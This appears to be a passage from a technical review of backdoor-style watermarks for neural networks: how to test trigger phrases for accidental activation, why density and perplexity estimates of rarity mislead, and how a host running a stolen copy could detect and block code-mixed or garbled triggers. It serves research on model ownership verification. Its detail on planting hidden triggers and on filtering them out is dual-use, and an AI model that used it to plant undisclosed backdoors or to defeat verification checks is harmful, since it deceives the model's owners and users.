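The test behind the last column of the table was easier for code-mixed triggers than for English ones, so the column is weaker evidence for code-mixed triggers than it looks. Li and colleagues put the same English phrases into the prompts for every model. These phrases were the trigger itself or a close variant for the models with English triggers, but only similar in meaning to the trigger for the code-mixed models.

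The zeros show that these models hadn't learned to respond to the topic in English, but not how they respond when the real trigger, such as the Chinese word for "unique" followed by the Russian word for "identifier", comes at the end of a longer message. It might set off the response as often as its English counterpart does. Users might still be safe, but only because hardly anyone would write that combination, not because the model responds precisely.

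Li and colleagues also changed two things at once, planting all the code-mixed triggers with MCEdit and all the English ones with another method. Either the form of the trigger or the planting method could explain the difference. They did plant English phrases with MCEdit for a separate comparison, but there they measured how well the mark survived pruning and how well the model answered questions. Running the accidental-activation prompts on that model, or on one with code-mixed triggers planted by FPEdit, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

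Cui and colleagues followed up with triggers based on 12 languages, including Bengali, Dutch, Thai and Turkish. They planted 11 triggers for each language. For the accident test, they used the natural sentences from which they had built the triggers, so the prompts again had a similar meaning but no mixing of languages. They compared two versions of the queries on a model with 0.8 billion parameters:

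- Plain queries, which were bare questions in the target language, produced secret answers 0.3% of the time on average. The rate was 1% in Bengali, Italian and Dutch, and zero in the other nine languages.
- Constructed queries, which placed the sentence inside a question with a local cultural reference, never produced one.

The difference between 0.3% and zero is too small to support much of a conclusion about the constructed form. Testing the source sentences is sensible, because they are the ordinary text closest in meaning to the triggers. But if the test used one source sentence per trigger, it covered only 132 different sentences, and even if none of them set off the trigger, the true rate for such sentences could be as high as about 2.3%. Generating many answers to each sentence improves the estimate for those sentences but doesn't cover any new ones. For users, the constructed queries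 also matter less than plain questions, which people ask far more often than they happen to include the owner's chosen cultural reference.

### What a fair test must contain

A fair test needs random traffic, near variants of the triggers, and messages from people who naturally write in the triggers' style.

The random traffic should come from real users. Alpaca is a poor substitute because a language model wrote most of its instructions, and they contain few of the typing errors, fragments and pasted tables that people send. Real traffic can also expose loose rules that the owner never thought of, though only if they affect enough queries to appear in the sample.

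To make near variants, the owner can start with every shorter version of each trigger, then move the trigger around within a message, change its capitals, replace one word, add a typing error and translate it. If the trigger has a template, the owner should keep the template and change its contents. The variants must be based on the model's own triggers, a requirement that the comparison with code-mixed triggers did not meet. Some variants must also be absent from the model's training, because good results on the near-triggers it was trained on may only show that it has memorised them.

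The owner should report the results for random queries and near variants separately. If a million random queries produce no secret answers and 1,000 near variants produce 600, the combined rate is only 0.06%, even though 60% of the variants set off the watermark.

FPEdit's trigger phrases look odd as messages to a chatbot, but "UNIQUE IDENTIFIER", "MODEL OWNER", "INITIAL RELEASE" and "MODEL LICENSE" would all make good column headings in a software inventory. An employee who pastes in a spreadsheet with these headings and asks for help could send several triggers at once, in capitals. If the question comes first and the headings are at the bottom of the message, the triggers are also where the models responded to them most.

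Code-mixed triggers need testing with bilingual users, many of whom switch languages within a sentence. Li and colleagues note that some real queries have the same pattern as their triggers. Few people mix Chinese with Russian, but those who do may do it every day. A random sample of a service's users could easily include none of them.

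## Why rarity is hard to estimate in complex distributions

A random sample can miss other groups besides bilingual users. The owner wants to know P(R), the probability that a legitimate query sets off the secret response, but rarely has enough real queries to count such unusual events. Substitutes, such as a generative model's score for the trigger or the distance from the trigger to the nearest stored query, can be wrong by enormous factors for photographs, long texts and wide tables. Even a correct figure can go out of date.

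### The densest input can be one that nobody sends

A generative model trained on legitimate inputs can score new ones. For continuous data such as pixel values, the score is a density, or probability per unit of volume. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a density becomes a probability only when it is added up over a region. If one region has 1,000 times the density of another but a billionth of its volume, it holds a millionth as much probability.

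In many dimensions, volume can completely outweigh density. Take a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, where each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The densest point is the origin, where every coordinate is 0. But each squared coordinate averages 1, so a sample's distance from the origin is about

√1,000 ≈ 31.6,

and nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample, yet the chance that a sample lands within distance 1 of the origin is about 1 in 10¹²⁸⁵.

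*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) describes the same effect with images. If pixels followed a Gaussian centred on mid-grey, the plain grey image would have the highest density, but samples would almost never look like it. An owner who rejected high-density triggers would therefore reject the grey image even though users would almost never send it. It is more dangerous to assume that a low-density trigger is rare, because the typical samples that users do send also have a far lower density than the grey image.

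The 2018 paper reports a similar problem in real image models. The researchers trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on one set of images and tested it on another. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Training images | Same images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
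| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical density differs by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave them higher densities than it gave CIFAR-10 photographs.

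Later researchers have explained this in several compatible ways. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that simple images vary in fewer directions, so the model can give them a high density in a region with almost no volume. That would explain why a model trained on photographs never generates house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula about entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a model has learned the legitimate distribution P perfectly, the average log-density of legitimate inputs minus that of inputs from another distribution Q is

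D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here D, which is never negative, measures how much Q differs from P, and H is entropy. If Q is much less spread out than P, the total can be negative, so the unfamiliar inputs get the higher density. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding slight random noise to the house numbers, which raised their entropy. The noise reversed the ranking almost completely, although the pictures still showed house numbers.

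A better generative model wouldn't solve the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even exact densities depend on how the data are expressed. Suppose half of a lender's loans are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000, and half between $20,000 and $30,000. Measured in dollars, the density is 0.0005 at $1,500 and 0.00005 at $25,000, so the smaller loan looks ten times as common. If the lender records the natural logarithm of each amount instead, the densities become 0.75 and 1.25, and the larger loan looks more common, even though the loans are the same and half still fall in each range.

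Density works better for tables than for images. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested it on 47 tables, most with fewer than 100 columns, in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), and rarely saw the failure known from images. Averaged over the tables, a normal record had a higher density than an anomalous one about 86% of the time, the best result among 14 methods. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. Density is therefore useful for flagging odd records in tables, but this result doesn't let an owner estimate rates anywhere near as low as one in a million.

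Text consists of separate symbols, so a language model can give each message a real probability. The most probable message can still be one that people hardly ever send. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But about 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, so together they come up 8% of the time, while 100 heads practically never comes up. The paper also cites translation experiments in which the model's most probable output was usually an empty string.

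High perplexity can mislead an owner in the same way. A 100-token message with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, yet users routinely send messages that improbable. How often users set off the response depends on the combined probability of all the messages that trigger it.

The best remedy is still to count how often real queries trigger the secret response. If there are no queries yet, the owner can test samples from a generative model of the expected users' queries instead. Sampling accounts for volume automatically, so the plain grey image never comes up, but the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

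### Most neighbourhoods are empty

*DeepSigns* treats a candidate input as lying in an unused region if few training images have activations within a distance ε of its own. When there are many dimensions, legitimate inputs can easily meet that condition too. For example, a table of customer applications with ten columns, each divided into ten ranges, has ten billion possible combinations, so a million applications fill at most 0.01% of them. Many of the empty combinations are implausible, but others describe ordinary customers who haven't applied yet.

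Collecting more data may hardly help. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, two random samples are typically √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart. A new sample's nearest neighbour is about 41 away among 50,000 stored samples, and still just under 40 away among a billion. If the owner sets ε at 35, almost every new legitimate sample will seem to come from an unused region. Real activations usually vary in fewer independent directions, so the problem should be milder, but the owner has to measure how much milder it is.

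Text has the same problem. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so any collection of text covers only a tiny fraction of them. Frequencies counted from the collection therefore give a probability of zero to every text not in it, whether that text is gibberish or an ordinary request for a recipe.

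The owner can check the neighbour test by running it on legitimate inputs that aren't stored, using the settings planned for the triggers. If 9,500 of 10,000 such inputs pass as unused, then even a pass for every candidate trigger means almost nothing, because a legitimate input would probably pass too. If only ten pass, the test is far more informative, but at 100 million queries a day, that 0.1% would still put 100,000 legitimate queries a day in supposedly unused regions. The test can help the owner choose candidates, but it can't establish how often legitimate inputs will activate them by accident.

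Anyone who publishes such a trigger set should report this pass rate along with ε. The held-out inputs should come from different people and, if possible, a later period. If one customer's near-identical photographs are on both sides of the split, the held-out ones will have close neighbours and the pass rate will look too low.

Distance also depends on which features the network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its internal features to pick out images of dogs. A standard distance measure ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the classifier to tell dogs from cats. If an owner trained this network to give a secret response to dogs, cats could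 also trigger it.

Irrelevant features cause a different problem because they add distance unrelated to the difference of interest. In this 2025 study, keeping only the most useful directions improved detection on larger networks by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image often made detection of other kinds worse, so someone screening for unknown inputs can't choose them in advance. An owner knows the candidate triggers and can look for directions that separate them from users' inputs. The owner should then confirm the separation on inputs that weren't used to choose the directions.

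Fitting a smooth distribution avoids the need for close neighbours but introduces other errors. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues fit one bell curve per class and acknowledge that activations may not follow it exactly. A class can have several clusters, as when photographs of trucks might include a large group of pickups and a small group of fire engines.

A single bell curve can badly underestimate how often inputs fall in a small, separate cluster. Suppose 99% of a class clusters around 0 and 1% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve fitted to the whole class has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which puts 10 seven standard deviations from the mean. Under that curve, about one input in a trillion would fall beyond 10, but half of the small cluster does, which is one input in 200. An owner who relied on the curve could mistake the small cluster for an unused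 tail and put a trigger there.

If the two clusters were equally large, the curve would instead peak at 5, where there are almost no inputs. The owner can fit several curves per class, use held-out data to choose how many, and look at the inputs in the supposed tails. But the fit will still be missing any cluster that the data don't contain.

### When one group's habit disappears in the average

The small cluster may be a group of people. If the group makes up a tiny part of current traffic, it barely affects the service's average accidental activation rate, however often its members set off the response.

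Suppose 0.1% of a bilingual population's queries match a code-mixed trigger pattern. The owner's log contains a million queries, but only 100 come from that population, so the expected number of matches is 0.1 and there is a 90% chance of finding none. The company then launches in the country where these people live. At 10 million queries a day, the launch brings

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 matches a day.

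If the model gives the secret answer to 60% of these queries, it does so 6,000 times a day. The trigger hasn't changed, and the log was accurate for the old users.

Using a larger general log is inefficient. The owner needs about 3,000 queries from the bilingual population to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match. If that population sends one in every 10,000 queries, the log would need to contain 30 million. Asking a few hundred bilingual people for permission to test a sample of their messages would be much more efficient.

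Real chatbot logs contain many small groups like this. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Researchers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering users free access in return for permission to publish the logs. About half are in English, and the rest are in more than 60 other languages, many with only a small share. The researchers report that the collection also captures code-switching, or changing languages within a conversation.

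But WildChat can't show how often people use a particular combination, such as Chinese followed by Russian. A language that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 appears in only about 100 conversations in the whole collection. If none of those contains the trigger, the true rate among speakers of that language could still be as high as 3%. The collection also comes from people who found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so it probably overrepresents programmers.

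Its records include dates, countries and coded internet addresses, which an owner can use to avoid some of these errors. The owner can calculate separate rates by language, country and type of task, and count distinct users as well as messages. For small groups, the report should give the number of users and the upper limit on the rate, since zero activations among 12 people is weak evidence that a trigger is rare.

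The groups can also be defined by occupation or hobby. Pharmacists type drug abbreviations, chess players paste strings of moves, and software testers deliberately send malformed text. An owner who plans to sell the model to hospitals should test it on hospital messages before the first sale, because the general log may contain almost none.

### When a rare input becomes common

An owner may test every group and still have to repeat the work a year later because users' queries change. If a popular new product shares its name with a trigger phrase, the phrase's share of queries might rise from one in ten million to one in 100,000. At 100 million queries a day, the number containing the phrase would rise from ten to 1,000. Slang, a new interface language, or a feature that adds text to users' messages can also make a trigger more common.

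Automated agents can change a trigger's frequency much more abruptly. If a developer happens to end a template with the trigger phrase, 1,000 copies of a program that sends one request a minute will send 1.44 million trigger inputs a day. The developer may never read the replies. Agents also pass along error messages, file names and web pages that no person would type into a chat window, so a log of human conversations is a poor guide to what agents send.

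Publication can make a random string common. "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username that the title of Land and Bartolo's paper refers to, was an obscure token until researchers wrote about its strange effects on language models in 2023. Curious people then began typing it into chatbots. The same could happen to a trigger that appears in a court record or a leaked file. If the trigger's secret answer appears beside it, a competitor's model may learn the pair from the web, and a match will no longer be good evidence of copying.

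Owners who run their own service can watch for these changes. If the secret answer is unusual, such as the Japanese word for hedgehog, they can count how often it appears in replies by day, country and application. If a service normally has one activation a day and activations occur independently, six or more in a day should happen by chance only about once in four and a half years, so six is a sensible alarm threshold. When the secret answer is an ordinary label, such as "positive", searching the replies for it doesn't help, so the owner has to run a sample of queries through an unmarked version of the model as well and investigate where the two versions disagree.

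Monitoring incoming queries also helps, since a new group may arrive before anyone reports an odd answer. The 2019 paper on typicality describes a test of whether a batch's average log-density is unusually low or high. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of batches of ordinary test images. But it can miss a change that leaves the average log-density the same. For example, a model trained on celebrity photographs gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of densities as the celebrity photographs.

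*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) found that perplexity was better at detecting a change in background or style, while a classifier's confidence was better at detecting a change in meaning. An owner could track both, but neither is likely to reveal a few thousand new users among millions, so the owner should also get advance notice of launches in new countries and of large new customers.

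When a trigger becomes too common, the model will still respond to it even if the owner removes it from the verification list. If the owner controls the service, the quickest fix is to send queries containing the trigger to an unmarked model. The owner can then retrain the marked model to answer the old trigger normally, plant a new trigger and repeat the accident tests. The new trigger needs its own sealed, dated record for any later dispute. The old record remains useful because a copy of the model stolen before the change still carries the old trigger.

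The owner can't correct copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The owner can publish a corrected version, but some users will keep the old one because it works and switching means testing their products again. Others have already fine-tuned it or merged it with another model. Users don't usually share their query logs with the owner, so the owner may not learn that a trigger has become common.

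Triggers for a released model have to stay rare for years, among users the owner will never observe. A long random string is safer than an odd but meaningful phrase, which could later become common, for example as a product name. The string can still spread if someone publishes it, and the owner can't disable the trigger afterwards. The secret answer should therefore do little harm to a stranger who receives it, which rules out a false "approved" from a model that screens loans.

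## When rare inputs look suspicious to the host

A long random string may stay rare for years, but it looks strange in a query log, so the host can refuse it. If the host refuses enough of the owner's queries, the number of matches falls below the threshold and the check fails, even though the copy still carries the mark.

### Rarity makes blocking cheap

Suppose the host knows the whole firing region R and refuses every query in it. This stops every trigger on the owner's list, because the list lies inside R. The only legitimate queries refused are those that also fall in R, and their share of the traffic is P(R), the accidental activation rate. At 100 million queries a day and a rate of one in a million, the host refuses 100 legitimate queries a day. If the owner gets the rate down to one accidental activation a year, the host refuses one legitimate query a year.

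Rarity alone doesn't protect a trigger region from a host who knows where it is. It even helps the host, because blocking a rarer region affects fewer legitimate users. Blocking a common region would disrupt many users, but those same users would otherwise be setting off the secret response by accident.

The owner's real protection is that the host doesn't know R. The host has to guess, by choosing some set B of queries to refuse. Let Q be the distribution from which the owner draws triggers. The filter then stops a share Q(B) of the triggers and a share P(B) of legitimate queries, and the host wants the first number to be high and the second low. Statisticians call the largest gap that any filter can achieve,

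max over B of [Q(B) − P(B)],

the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 1 if the triggers and users' queries never overlap. It is 0 only if the owner draws triggers from the same distribution as users' queries, in which case a filter that stops half the triggers also turns away half the users. With any other kind of trigger, a host who knows enough about both distributions can do better than chance.

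Test inputs also become less secret with use. Once a host learns which queries were tests, it can easily block those exact inputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that each owner write a separate set of phrases, because their published examples are no longer secret.

### Rare one by one, ordinary in style

Drawing triggers from the users' own distribution may sound incompatible with rarity, but a single input can be extremely rare even if its style is completely ordinary. The formula for perplexity shows why. If a language model gives a text of N tokens the probability p, then

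perplexity = p^(−1/N), and so p = perplexity^(−N).

At a perplexity of 43, a four-token phrase has a probability of about one in 3.4 million, and a 100-token message has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶³. If these probabilities matched users' behaviour, a service with 100 million queries a day would receive the short phrase about 29 times a day and would never receive the long message. A perplexity filter would treat the two alike because they have the same perplexity. An owner could therefore pick ten long, ordinary messages that nobody else will ever send, and the host would have no statistical reason to refuse them.

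A model trained on an ordinary message as a trigger may not learn to require the whole message. In the film-review experiment by Yang and colleagues, two fragments of the trigger sentence worked more than 90% of the time. Legitimate users are more likely to write a fragment of an ordinary message than a fragment of a garbled string. Owners therefore choose odd triggers to limit the harm from partial learning, but the host can see that these triggers are odd. This causes most of the conflict between rarity and concealment.

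If a model responded only to the exact text, as Wang and colleagues intend, a long ordinary message would suit both users and the owner. The authentication tags that Zhao and colleagues hide in fluent text come closest to this ideal, but they need a separate program running alongside the model. *CTCC* uses two ordinary messages that are unusual only in how they relate to each other, so a filter that scores only the wording misses them.

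### Which trigger images an autoencoder can pick out

For images, Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, measured how easily a host could detect nine kinds of trigger. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images usually rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The first measure is the error

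‖x − rebuilt(x)‖²,

summed over all pixels. The second is how much the classifier's answer changes between the original image and the rebuilt one. For each measure, Namba and Sakuma set a threshold that about 5% of ordinary images exceed, and they counted a trigger as detected if it exceeded either threshold. The table gives the share of triggers detected for seven of the nine kinds.

| Trigger image | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
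|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "TEST" stamp | 100% | 14% | 98% | 92% |
| Blue "TEST" stamp | Not tested | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Red heart stamp | Not tested | 10% | 98% | 99% |
| Added noise | 49% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from an unrelated dataset | 28% | 12% | 27% | 3.7% |
| Slightly altered images near a class boundary | 23% | 3.3% | 100% | 47% |
| Random pixels, as in *DeepSigns* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

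Random pixels are easy to detect on every dataset. For the other triggers, the result depends heavily on the dataset. On traffic signs, a blue stamp stood out, but a grey one mostly didn't. The results on signs may also be weaker because Namba and Sakuma gave the host only about 2,000 signs to learn from, compared with 5,000 photographs for each CIFAR dataset.

The combined test flags a query that exceeds either threshold, so it flags between 5% and 10% of ordinary images. It flagged only 3.7% of the unrelated images on CIFAR-100, so it was no better than chance at finding them. Those images were handwritten 1s, which contain large flat areas and are probably easy to rebuild. The rebuilt picture presumably still looks like a 1, so the classifier's answer hardly changes either. Anyone looking at the queries would notice at once that a handwritten 1 isn't a photograph, so a trigger that passes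 one automatic test can still be conspicuous.

The detection rate matters to the owner because it determines how many triggers still get an answer. Suppose the owner sends 20 triggers and needs eight matches, as in the main *DeepSigns* test. If the filter stops 27% of them, about 15 get through and the check should succeed, but if it stops 98%, fewer than one gets through on average.

A host that receives 100 million queries a day would turn away 5 to 10 million legitimate ones if it refused everything the combined test flags, which few businesses could accept. A commercial filter would need a much stricter threshold, and the table doesn't show how many triggers would still exceed it.

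Namba and Sakuma's own triggers avoid the visible difference altogether. They take 30 ordinary training images, leave every pixel unchanged and give each one a wrong label, so that one particular dog is a "cat". The host receives the picture without the label and, they argue, can't distinguish it from any other training image. This is the case in which P and Q are equal, with two qualifications:

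- The argument compares triggers with training images, but the host compares them with what users send. If the model learned from tidy studio photographs and customers upload blurry phone pictures, the triggers will stand out for their quality.
- It covers only the query. The picture and the answer together are still odd, because anyone can see that the model has called a dog a cat.

Accidentally sending a near-copy of the mislabelled dog is also worse for users than accidentally sending a handwritten 1, because they get a wrong answer to a sensible question.

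A host can also score an image from the classifier's raw outputs. The energy score is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zₖ),

where zₖ is the classifier's raw output for class k. Familiar images tend to have lower energy. With ten classes, one output of 10 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −10, while ten outputs of 1 give about −3.3. But the score depends on what the model has learned, and marking trains the model on the triggers. A strange picture can therefore end up with energy as low as a familiar one. This could happen with the street-scene patches of Yu and colleagues, because marking trains the model on many patches from the same picture. An autoencoder trained separately on ordinary photographs would have no such familiarity with them.

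### What perplexity filters can separate

Perplexity is the usual test for text. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, who scored their inputs with Llama 2 Chat, and *CTCC*, which used GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Text | Llama 2 Chat | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 60 | 124 | 48 |
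| Ordinary instructions from Dolly | 26 | 173 | 166 |
| Garbled keys of Xu and colleagues | 1,813 | 245 | 1,048 |
| Strings of under-trained tokens | 6,792 | – | – |
| Chain & Hash triggers | – | 168 | 86 |
| FPEdit's short phrases | 43 | – | – |
| Contradictions across turns | – | 74 | 79 |

In every column, the triggers made of ordinary words score within or close to the range of ordinary instructions, and the garbled ones score higher. The size of the gap depends on the scoring model: the garbled keys have about six times the perplexity of Dolly's instructions under Llama 3, but only 1.4 times under GPT-2. A host that used GPT-2 would have trouble blocking the keys without also refusing many ordinary requests.

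The same phrases can get very different perplexity scores in different studies. FPEdit's phrases average 43 in the test by Wang and colleagues, and between 90 and 265 when Li and colleagues score them with three other models. So a claim that one method's triggers have lower perplexity than another's means little unless the same model scored both.

Average perplexity also doesn't show how many legitimate queries a host would refuse. Dolly's instructions have a mean perplexity of 26 and a standard deviation of 113, so a few probably have very high scores. Given only these two figures, up to 1.3% of the instructions could have a perplexity above 1,000. If users' queries were similar, a host that refused everything above 1,000 could turn away up to 1.3 million queries a day out of 100 million. The true number may be far smaller, but estimating it requires the share of real queries above the threshold,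 which none of these studies reports. The garbled keys' perplexity also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1,290, so some keys may score much lower than their average.

Fluent phrases can also be easier to plant. When Wang and colleagues planted triggers with their editing method, only about 7% of the garbled ones worked, compared with 100% of the natural phrases. An owner who wants to mark a model this way may have to use real words.

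### How code-mixed triggers seek both goals

Code-mixed triggers are an attempt to write something that users almost never write but that a language model finds fairly predictable. Li and colleagues build them from English phrases in four steps:

1. For each word in the phrase, a program decides at random whether to translate it. If so, it picks one of a small set of languages at random and substitutes the translation.
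2. The program repeats this many times to get a pool of variants, such as the Chinese and Russian version of "unique identifier".
3. It discards variants that aren't mixed enough. The score must be at least 30%, which Li and colleagues describe as fairly high compared with existing collections of mixed-language text.
4. From the remaining variants, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

The third step benefits users by setting a threshold for language mixing, which removes variants that a speaker of one language might type. A simple mixing score is the share of words that aren't in the text's most common language. A phrase translated entirely into Russian scores 0%, and a phrase with one Chinese and one Russian word scores 50%.

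The last step is meant to hide the trigger from the host. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because multilingual models represent words with the same meaning similarly across languages. The Russian word for "identifier" may then be a fairly natural continuation of the Chinese word for "unique".

Li and colleagues call a perplexity normal if it is at most one standard deviation above the average for Alpaca's instructions, and abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations above it. The table lists both limits for each scoring model, then the average perplexity of each kind of trigger.

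| Scoring model | Normal up to | Abnormal above | English phrases | All mixed variants | Selected mixed variants | Garbled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99 | 159 | 104 | 119 | 96 | 1,135 |
| Mistral | 95 | 170 | 90 | 94 | 55 | 909 |
| Qwen | 168 | 301 | 265 | 259 | 153 | 1,860 |

Translation alone does not make the phrases more predictable. Before selection, the mixed variants score about the same as the English phrases or slightly worse. The selection in the last step lowers the average by 19% on Llama and 41% on the other two models, which brings it into the normal range on all three.

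The benefit may be smaller in practice. Li and colleagues scored the triggers with the model as it was before marking. A host can use a different model, and a variant may score well partly because of quirks in the model that scored it. The owner can reduce this risk by selecting variants that score well with several models, but two-word triggers offer few variants to choose from. If each word can stay in English or change to one of five languages, a phrase has at most 36 variants, and the mixing threshold removes some of those.

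Cui and colleagues use a different construction for their triggers in 12 languages. They start with a sentence in the target language, such as Thai or Polish, and replace some of its noun phrases with equivalents from other less common languages. They accept a replacement only if it has a higher semantic density,

density = average distance to the nearest words in meaning / number of tokens.

A word scores highly if few others have a similar meaning and the model can write it in few tokens. The method then borrows grammar, such as word order or endings, from yet another language. Every token still belongs to a real word in some language, which is meant to keep the perplexity moderate.

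Cui and colleagues report an average perplexity of 96 for their triggers, 104 for the earlier code-mixed ones, 153 for English phrases and 1,302 for garbled keys. Alpaca's instructions average about 89. The large gap between garbled keys and everything else is convincing, and Li and colleagues found it too. I find the difference between 96 and 104 unconvincing because the numbers may come from different scoring models. Cui and colleagues scored their own triggers with a small Qwen model, while the 1,302 and 153 equal the averages of Li and colleagues' results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

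Cui and colleagues also say that no single trigger scores above 102. But their Indonesian triggers average 102 with a standard deviation of 11, so some must score higher. The 102 is probably the highest average for any language.

### Passing a language identifier

A mixed-language trigger can have normal perplexity and still be easy to recognise, because a program can check which languages a query contains. Cui and colleagues tested two standard language identifiers, fastText and CLD3. They counted a query as flagged if the identifier found mixed languages or a language other than the target one.

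| Query | fastText | CLD3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural question in the target language | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Code-mixed trigger by itself | 38.0% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Trigger inside a question in the target language | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

The trigger alone is about 12 times as likely to be flagged as a natural question is. Putting it inside an ordinary question with a local cultural reference removes nearly all of the difference, since most of the words are then in one language. Cui and colleagues call these figures preliminary. If they tested one query per trigger, for 132 triggers, then about five queries with embedded triggers were flagged (4.1%) and about four natural questions (3.1%), so the test is too small to show whether a small difference remains.

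Unlike FPEdit's phrases, which the owner sends alone, a trigger hidden in a longer question has to work in the middle of other text, so the model must respond to a wider set of inputs. Few users will write the mixed-language part themselves, but anyone who quotes it in a longer message is more likely to set off the trigger.

Li and colleagues answered the same concern by comparing a five-token version of their triggers with three collections of text from people who mix languages, including conversations in Chinese and English from Hong Kong. The triggers' mixing score of 42% was close to the 40% for a set of exam questions in Arabic and English. However, the triggers switched between writing systems more often and used 2.7 writing systems on average, compared with 2.0 in all three collections.

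The averages obscure a clear difference between the two kinds of text, which Li and colleagues consider comparable. For ten triggers, an average of 2.7 with the reported spread fits seven that use three writing systems and three that use two, whereas text with three was almost absent from the collections. Li and colleagues correctly reply that each collection contains only two languages and that real conversations can contain more. How much this helps depends on the service, since a host with few multilingual customers would lose little by refusing such queries. The owner could restrict the triggers to languages that share an alphabet, or to a pair that people in the host's market often combine. Either change would make the triggers less conspicuous but accidental activation more likely.

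### Hosts that nobody tested

Both code-mixing studies assume the host knows that the model carries a mark but not what kind, and so uses general filters such as perplexity. Neither tested a host who had read the paper and was looking for mixtures of less common languages. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) studied hosts who adapt to the scheme they face and found that these hosts can defeat many recent fingerprints.

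Cryptographers normally assume that an opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. By that standard, the secret in a code-mixed trigger is the choice of phrase and languages. A two-word phrase has at most 36 variants, so the choice of languages adds little secrecy, and the owner needs a phrase that nobody would guess. Translating a published phrase such as "unique identifier" isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues' authentication tags meet this standard because a host who knows how they work still can't recognise a hidden tag without the key.

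The tests described here also score each query separately, but an owner sends a whole list, and weak evidence from each query can add up to strong evidence about the account. Suppose ten code-mixed triggers arrive from one account without surrounding questions, and the language identifier flags each with a probability of 37.4%, independently of the others. The probability that it flags at least three is then 79%, compared with 0.3% for ten natural questions, which it flags at 3.1% each. For ten triggers inside ordinary questions, the probability is only 0.7%, but the host may still detect them if the questions resemble each other in some other way, such as sharing a template.

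The two studies also did not combine perplexity with language identification in a single filter. Namba and Sakuma combined their two measures for images. This hardly raised the detection rate for most triggers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it raised the rate for grey "TEST" stamps from 81% with the better measure alone to 92% with both.

Before marking the model, an owner can test whether a host who knows the method could detect the triggers. The owner generates a few thousand spare triggers with the planned method, collects real queries from the kind of service where a copy might appear, and trains a classifier to separate them. The owner can then report the share of triggers the classifier catches when it may refuse only a fixed share of legitimate queries, such as 0.1%, which is 100,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily queries. If it catches 95% of the triggers,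 they are hidden only from hosts who don't know the method. If it catches about 0.1%, it does no better than chance, although a better classifier might.

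## Whether the watermark survives retraining and copying

A thief can steal a model's weights and retrain them, or query the model and train a new one on its answers. A rare trigger may help the watermark survive retraining, because the thief's data are unlikely to contain the trigger and so unlikely to overwrite the model's response to it. When the thief copies answers instead, a rare trigger usually hurts the owner, because the thief is unlikely to send it and record the response.

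### Retraining stolen weights

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error on the new data would change if the weight changed slightly. If a token never appears in the new data, its embedding gets no gradient through the model's input. But all text passes through the same later layers, which fine-tuning changes whatever the new data contains, so a rare trigger is only partly protected.

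Early results, such as the fine-tuning tests by Adi and colleagues, were encouraging. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) cited several early studies as evidence that backdoor watermarks resist fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the weights, usually the smallest).

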